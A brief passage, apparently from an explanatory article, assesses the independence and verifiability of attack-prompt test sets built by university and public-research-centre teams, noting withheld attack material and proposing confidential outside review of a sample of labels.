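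Young and Liu work at universities, and Bassani and Sanchez at a public research centre, so none of them was testing an employer's product. Independence doesn't guarantee a good test, as the different mixes in Young's two sets show. Young and the Joint Research Centre also withheld attack material to prevent misuse, which makes their labels harder to check. They could let a second independent group review a random sample of the prompts in confidence and publish how many labels it disputed.
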